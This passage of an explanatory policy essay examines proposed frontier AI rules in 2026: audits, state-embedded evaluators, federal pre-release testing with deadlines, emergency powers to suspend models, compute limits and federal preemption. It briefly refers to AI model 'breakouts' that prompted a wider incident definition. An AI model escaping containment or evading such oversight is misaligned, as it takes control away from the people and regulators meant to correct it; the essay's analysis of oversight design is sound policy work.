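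Stronger rules might also protect the leading companies from new competitors. If audits and tests cost every developer $10 million a year, that would be 10 per cent of a $100 million research budget but only 0.1 per cent of a $10 billion one. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, compares such requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *RTFB* (2026) that California's new bills put meaningful restrictions only on frontier laboratories, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage. Both could be right, since a rule can burden the leaders but be a larger burden, relative to size, for the next company to join them. Nobody has measured either effect for frontier AI.

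### What free-speech law allows

In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, a federal appeals court applied the constitutional distinction between compelled facts and compelled opinions to a rule about minerals that might finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2014, and again in 2015, the court struck down the requirement that companies say their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", because that phrase implied moral blame for a war. It left the rest of the reporting rule in place.

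*X Corp. v. Bonta* is more relevant to AI developers. California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In September 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies take positions on controversial subjects. The state agreed in 2025 not to enforce it.

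SB 53 largely avoids the problem by letting companies describe their risks in their own words. These two cases pose less of a threat to rules that require developers to test a model or delay its release, because such rules mainly regulate conduct. A developer might still argue that publishing weights is a form of speech.

### What the new proposals would add

On 7 December 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, and State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Neither is law, and because Newsom's term ends in January 2027, his successor would decide whether to sign them. The table compares what these bills and other current proposals would let someone do.

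| Addition | What it would allow | Where it appears | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | An auditor checks whether a company follows its rules | Illinois SB 315; draft Great American AI Act | Illinois audits start in 2028; federal draft not introduced |
| Embedded evaluators | Experts chosen by the state oversee a company from within | California AB 1 | Introduced |
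| Pre-release test with a deadline | Federal experts test a model and recommend safeguards | OpenAI's federal blueprint | Company proposal |
| Power to stop | Officials suspend training, internal use or release | California AB 1; plans by Anthropic and ARI | AB 1 introduced; the others are proposals |
| Limits on development | The state limits computing power for research or delays internal use | California SB 27 | Introduced |

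None of these proposals is known to include a general waiting period before release like the one for mergers. OpenAI's test would work somewhat like one, because the company would have to wait for the result or the deadline. SB 27 would let the state delay the internal use of models that automate AI research, but that is a different decision from release.

One objection to all these powers is that the authority would lack the staff to use them. This is a serious concern, because officials missed the General Motors ignition defect even though they had both information and power. But each proposal needs different staff, and some need far fewer people than others.

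### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that advocates had failed to get into the California and New York laws, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains. An audit moves much of the work from the state to private firms, but ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law, says there is no healthy market of independent verifiers today. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that lawmakers in California are still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits. The state has begun to prepare by passing SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verifiers, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence.

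Khan questions whether a private market is necessary. Governments use private assessors when they have too many companies to inspect, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could examine them directly, perhaps sooner, and wouldn't depend on the companies for fees.

ARI's plan starts with government examiners for this reason. Private verifiers would join later, and only for risks where the regulator had certified that enough competent ones existed. Developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, with a cap on how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer. Private firms could help determine whether a company followed its framework, but only the government would decide whether the framework was good enough.

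AB 1 would place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers. Unlike an annual auditor, they could notice a hurried test or a change of plan while managers were still deciding. The bill would require companies to assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally as well as before releasing it. Its strictest duties apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, so they would cover a new company with a powerful model and little revenue, which SB 53 largely does not. According to Mowshowitz, the bill also lowers the computing threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, the same as Europe's.

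Assigning ten evaluators to each of five companies, at a full cost of $500,000 per person, would cost California $25 million a year. A large state can afford that, but it would be harder to find fifty people who understand frontier models, don't hold shares in the companies and will work for a state salary. Evaluators who sit beside a company's staff every day might also become sympathetic to them or hope for a job there. ARI would rotate evaluators between companies and restrict their moves into company jobs, which protects their independence but further shrinks the pool of candidates.

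### Tests that end with a deadline

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, test the most capable ones before public release. Testing would be mandatory once CAISI had the capacity, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. But CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline for any reason, including a staff shortage, the developer could release the model without penalty.

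Under the last rule, a company could release a model because CAISI lacked the staff to test it in time. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each test takes 30 days, and five companies submit models in the same week with a 30-day deadline. CAISI would finish two tests on time, and the other three models could be released untested. Such queues are likely because close competitors often release models within weeks of each other. A company that expected a bad result could even submit its model when the queue was longest.

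Khan suggests a limited extension when CAISI misses the deadline. With 30 extra days, the two teams could test four of the five models. If companies had to wait for their tests to finish before release, all five models would be tested, but the last company would wait 90 days through no fault of its own. That delay would give the industry a strong reason to support a larger budget for CAISI, whereas under OpenAI's rule companies lose nothing if CAISI stays small.

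Khan estimates that the draft Great American AI Act implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. She thinks that computing power for the tests would be relatively cheap, and that expert salaries and secure facilities for classified work would be harder to fund. Faster hiring rules, which OpenAI also recommends, wouldn't close the pay gap with the companies.

### Power to stop a model

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. The two companies agree on government testing but not on who should make the final decision about deployment. Unlike OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's would have an effect even if every developer ignored bad publicity.

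AB 1 would let the California Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders. According to Bauer-Kahan's summary, the office could use them to contain a critical safety incident or obtain information about one, and Newsweek reports that they could suspend a model's training, use or release. If officials must wait for an incident before issuing an order, they may be able to stop a breakout from spreading but not a dangerous launch that has yet to hurt anyone. AB 1 would also widen the definition of an incident to include the summer's breakouts and cut the reporting deadline to 24 hours, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

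A few people could sign a federal emergency order, but under ARI's plan it would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. An office that had only the company's own report would struggle to meet that standard against the company's experts. Evaluators already inside the company could supply the evidence, so the two main parts of AB 1 depend on each other.

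ARI proposes another way to reduce the need for expert judgement in a crisis. Each framework would have to state in advance which test results or model behaviour would require the company to stop. An official would then need to establish only that the model had reached that threshold. Examiners would have done the difficult work earlier, when they decided whether the threshold was in the right place.

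SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully. Critics called this technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a technology-law think tank. Newsom's administration now recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This remains infeasible for models whose weights have been published, because no order can recall them. The state would have to act before publication, so it would need to know the planned release date as well as the test results.

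### Limits on computing power for research

SB 27, which goes furthest, would require developers to publish independently verified monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and serving customers. The Office of Emergency Services could then cap the share for frontier research, set a minimum share for reducing risks, and delay or restrict the internal use of models that automate AI research. The bill would affect decisions that a company makes long before it has anything to release.

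A limit on the share of computing power that a company uses for research can be weaker than it looks. A company held to 40 per cent could double its research from 40 units to 80 by doubling its total computing power from 100 units to 200. It could also reclassify some research as customer service, such as by training on data from models that customers are using. An OpenAI employee who writes as Roon told his followers that he was worried about limits of this kind, though he supported other parts of the bill. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but says he wouldn't have a year earlier, because he feared officials would implement it badly. He changed his mind because he thinks AI could begin improving itself within a year, so readers who doubt that forecast have less reason to accept the risk of bad implementation.

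The staffing objection is strongest against SB 27, because officials would have to decide how fast the whole field should move with no accepted way to measure the danger. An evaluator under AB 1 can compare a company's conduct with a written rule. An office whose main experience is with fires, floods and earthquakes would need a new scientific staff before it could choose a defensible number under SB 27. Even if it never chose one, the monthly reports would be useful because they would show how much of each company's computing power goes to making its models safer.

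### The federal draft and its bar on state rules

Congress could prevent California from trying any of this. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment in June 2026 (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026), but hadn't introduced it as a bill by early December. The draft would require transparency from frontier developers, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and would give a role to independent verification organisations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. For three years after enactment, it would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

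A single national rule would spare companies from satisfying several states' rules, and a federal agency can use classified intelligence that California lacks. But Congress can bar state rules immediately, while a testing office takes years to build. Khan warns of a gap after the state laws end and before the federal system works. To avoid this, ARI would let federal compliance replace a state requirement only where the federal requirement covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well. States could still impose stricter requirements under ARI's approach.

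The timing could matter even for laws that states have already passed. If Congress enacted the draft in mid-2027, the bar would last until mid-2030, and Illinois's audits are due to begin in 2028.
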